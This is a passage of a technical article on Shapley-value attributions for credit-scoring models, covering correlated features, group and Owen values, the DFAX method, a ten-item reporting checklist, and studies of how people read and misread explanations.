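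Aas and colleagues measure the dependence between two features with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of rows that the features put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is about 0.71 for the loan amount and repayment. But tau would be zero between a normally distributed feature with mean zero and the square of that feature, so it also helps to train a flexible model to predict each feature from all the others. This can reveal that several features jointly determine another. For example, a loan of \$20,000 over five years at 6% interest costs \$387 a month, so if the model being explained includes the term and interest rate, they belong in the same group as the amount and repayment.

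**The input.** The applicant's high loan and high repayment fit together, since people with $a = 2$ have an average repayment of 1.8. An applicant with $a = 2$ and $r = -2$ would be almost nine conditional standard deviations from that average. If missed payments are left out, $f$ gives this second applicant a score of −6 and $g$ gives −2. A person should review such a case, however clear the explanation looks.

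Computing interventional values creates synthetic inputs with similar combinations, even for ordinary applicants. It might pair the \$20,000 loan with someone else's repayment of \$60 a month, which is less than the first month's interest of \$100. One test is to train a classifier to distinguish synthetic rows from real ones, then check whether retrained models give different predictions for the rows it easily identifies as synthetic. If they do, the scores depend on predictions that the data did not determine. The lender can then train the model on masked inputs or, more simply, replace the linked features together.

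Sudjianto and Burakov treated credit limit, balance and utilisation (the balance divided by the limit) as one block, because replacing one alone would create a record that no applicant could have. The model's typical error on the resulting mixed records was 0.24 to 0.27 in log-odds, about the same as on real refused applicants (0.23 to 0.30). This suggests that the mixing did little harm, though they did not test replacing the three features separately.

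### Scoring correlated features as a group

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) uses the ordinary Shapley formula but treats each group of features as one player, so all the features in a group are revealed together. The loan case has two groups, which can be revealed in two orders. Revealing the loan's terms moves the score from 0 to 2 if they come first and from 1 to 3 if they come second, so the group's attribution is 2.

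Grouping makes the explanation more stable. The loan amount's score is −2, 0.7 or 0 in the first three rows of the table, but the group's score is always 2. Aas and colleagues also point out that a group of correlated features may be among the ten most important even when none of its members is. Grouping reduces computation too, because explaining 50 features in five groups cuts the number of subsets by a factor of about 35 trillion.

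The scores of the features in a group do not always add up to the group's score. Jullum and colleagues prove that they do for conditional values if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each group. If the model instead multiplies three features, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero, each feature gets 1/3. Two of them add up to 2/3, but they get 1/2 when scored as a group.

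However, a group score hides how much each feature contributes. A model that subtracts the loan amount and one that ignores it can get the same group score of 2, and features with scores of 3 and −3 would give a group score of 0. In a car-insurance example, Jullum and colleagues put 13 features into a group called "Personal Information", which raised the predicted risk for a mother of four more than any other group did. They attribute this to her 27-mile commute and two children who drive, which is plausible, but the group's score isn't enough to confirm it. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a high score for their credit block does not show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. A lender that has to give specific reasons therefore needs a further step, such as running the model on a smaller loan with the repayment adjusted to match.

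*Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value, which divides credit first between groups and then within each group. For the refused loan, this gives −2 to the amount and 4 to the repayment under $f$, but 0 and 2 under $g$. The Owen value therefore restores the attributions for individual features, but they again differ between $f$ and $g$.

Another option is to remove some of the correlated features. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP sometimes gives two correlated features opposite signs, as in the first row of the table. The study started with the 25 features that SHAP ranked highest. It then removed the lower-ranked feature from each highly correlated pair, unless that feature was in the top ten, until 20 were left. This produces a simpler model, but it relies on SHAP's ranking, which correlation makes unreliable.

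### Attributions built only from real data

Grouping reduces the number of unrealistic inputs but doesn't remove them all. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* avoids them completely with a method called DFAX. It takes real data points and the model's predictions for them, and scores feature $s$ by

$$I_s = p_s(x_s \mid \text{same predicted class}) - p_s(x_s \mid \text{other classes}),$$

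where $p_s$ is the estimated density of the feature's values. A value scores highly if it is common among cases with the same prediction and rare among the others. DFAX never runs the model on an altered input.

Li and Ting developed DFAX and tested it on 100 cases from each of ten tabular, text and image datasets. They computed deletion and insertion scores using random values for the missing features. DLIME is a version of LIME that fits its linear model to a cluster of real data points.

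| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Random scores | 0.571 | 0.584 |

Another test, on breast-tumour data, kept the highest-scoring half of each cell's 314 genes and randomised the rest. The model's prediction stayed the same for 96% of cells when DFAX scored the genes and 80% when DLIME did.

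These are large gains, but the tests use synthetic inputs. Li and Ting reply that their rule against such inputs applies to building an explanation, not to evaluating one. That is consistent, but a model's confidence in partly randomised inputs is a doubtful measure of an explanation's quality. SHAP's insertion score is also worse than random, which is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect results on models whose formulas Carmichael and Scheirer could read.

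DFAX scores also don't show whether the model uses a feature. Suppose a classifier predicts "high" whenever $x_1$ is above 0 and ignores $x_2$, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. At the input (2, 2), exact densities give both features a score of 0.108. At $x_1 = 0.5$, the score of $x_1$ would be 0.70 because values near the average are more common. DFAX also scores each feature separately, so it gives zero to both coin flips when the outcome is their product. Its scores describe which values go with a prediction, so they suit questions about the data better than questions about the model.

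Methods that compare whole cases can detect combinations of features, but they run out of similar cases. If a match has to fall in the same tenth of the population on each of four independent features, 10,000 applicants include one match on average. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how such shortages affect estimates of how much a block of features changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known. For example, if the block raises the probability from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 in log-odds. One of their methods estimates this change by counting defaulters and non-defaulters among similar real records.

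With 100,000 records, the method's typical error for the revolving-credit block was 0.22. With 2,500 records, the error was 0.62, higher than the roughly 0.47 from giving every applicant a score of zero. For instalment debt, which had a weak effect, the method did no better than a score of zero even with 100,000 records. Before using such a method, an analyst should count the similar cases for each outcome and give no score where there are only a few.

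### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that any study using attributions should report.

| Item | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. The model, its training data and the output explained | Comparing scores for different outputs, such as a probability and its log-odds |
| 2. What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling | Comparing a group's score with a single feature's |
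| 3. The baseline | Leaving readers to guess what the input was compared with |
| 4. The value function or method of altering inputs | Hiding what "absent" means |
| 5. The path, or the way of sampling subsets of features | Hiding choices that affect the scores |
| 6. The axioms that the method does and doesn't satisfy | Assuming guarantees that it lacks |
| 7. The number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty | Mistaking sampling noise for a finding |
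| 8. The effect of randomising the model's weights or training labels | Trusting scores that hardly depend on the model |
| 9. At least one test of faithfulness and one of stability | Trusting scores because they look plausible |
| 10. Known failures that could apply | Claiming more than the scores support |

The same choices help when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both explain the same output and features, then that they use the same value function and baseline, and finally that neither has a large sampling error. A disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks. In the loan table, the scores of −2 and 0.7 for the loan amount fail the second check.

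Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit model, and their example shows that a completed checklist can still contain mistakes. They report "no sampling error" because the algorithm is exact, but the 1,000 background rows are a sample. They also warn that interventional values understate the joint effect of two correlated features, which is not always true. In the loan case, these values give the pair exactly the 2 points it adds to the score.

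The checklist also doesn't cover whether the input being explained resembles the training data, or whether the attribution stays similar when the model is retrained. Its stability tests alter only the input. A study that draws conclusions beyond one model should report the results of both checks.

### Looking at an explanation is not a check

Asking an expert whether the explanation makes sense should not replace these steps. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect the people who read them. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases 3,735 times, using five datasets that included real card payments. They judged whether each case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

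The screen showed the model's score and, except in a control condition, the four features with the largest Shapley values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues randomly varied which of eight kinds of Shapley value appeared and kept the rest of the screen the same. Their statistical model accounted for differences between participants and in case difficulty. The table gives odds ratios relative to no explanation, where 1 means no effect.

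| Shapley value shown | Higher confidence | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual (compared with cases that have a different prediction) | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Baseline of average values | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Interventional | 1.11 | 0.76 |

An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50% chance of reporting high confidence to 61%. Conditional values therefore made participants more confident, but none of the eight kinds reliably improved their accuracy, which depended much more on how accurate the model's own score was.

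The estimates for accuracy are imprecise. The standard error for conditional values implies a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 1.44, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The evidence that people were more confident is stronger, with an interval from about 1.2 to 2.0. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's advice. Their results fit that concern, but greater confidence doesn't show that people followed wrong predictions more often.

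The participants also saw approximate scores, which a neural network estimated quickly enough for live use. For conditional values, the network's top feature matched that of a slower, more accurate calculation only 63% of the time on average. Participants' confidence rose most with the explanations based on conditional values, so a reader's confidence is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

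Standard faithfulness measures, such as the deletion score, also did not predict how clear people found the explanations or how confident they felt. A lender needs to test separately whether the attribution scores match the model and whether they help its staff.

### Scores read as facts about the world

Even correct scores can mislead readers who apply them to the wrong question. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% clearly treated the scores as facts about the data, for example by concluding that a feature with a positive score increases the outcome. Another 15% used ambiguous language. The mistake was no less common in the 109 papers from leading journals, where the rate was about 44%, as inferred from the review's figures. The sample covers only business research,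 and judging wording is partly subjective.

Ragodos and colleagues then simulated loan approvals using a known formula. They trained a neural network that was 86% accurate and used SHAP to explain its decision about a 61-year-old married man. SHAP gave the highest score to his lack of late payments, although credit score had the largest effect in the formula. It gave being married a negative score, although being married improved an applicant's chances.

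Some of this mismatch is not an error, because interventional scores depend on how far a value is from the average. A feature can have a large score simply because its value is unusual. The signs can differ for the same reason. For example, late payments reduce the chance of approval, so an applicant with none correctly gets a positive score for that feature. When Ragodos and colleagues divided each score by the feature's distance from its average, the rank correlation with the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6. It rose further when they made the features independent, so correlation caused part of the remaining mismatch.

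They advise researchers to use the scores only to suggest hypotheses, and then to test those hypotheses by other means. In the loan case, people with larger loans usually have larger repayments too, and the predicted log-odds of default rise by an average of 0.8 for each standard deviation increase in loan amount. Yet someone who read the score of −2 as a fact about borrowers would conclude that larger loans are safer.
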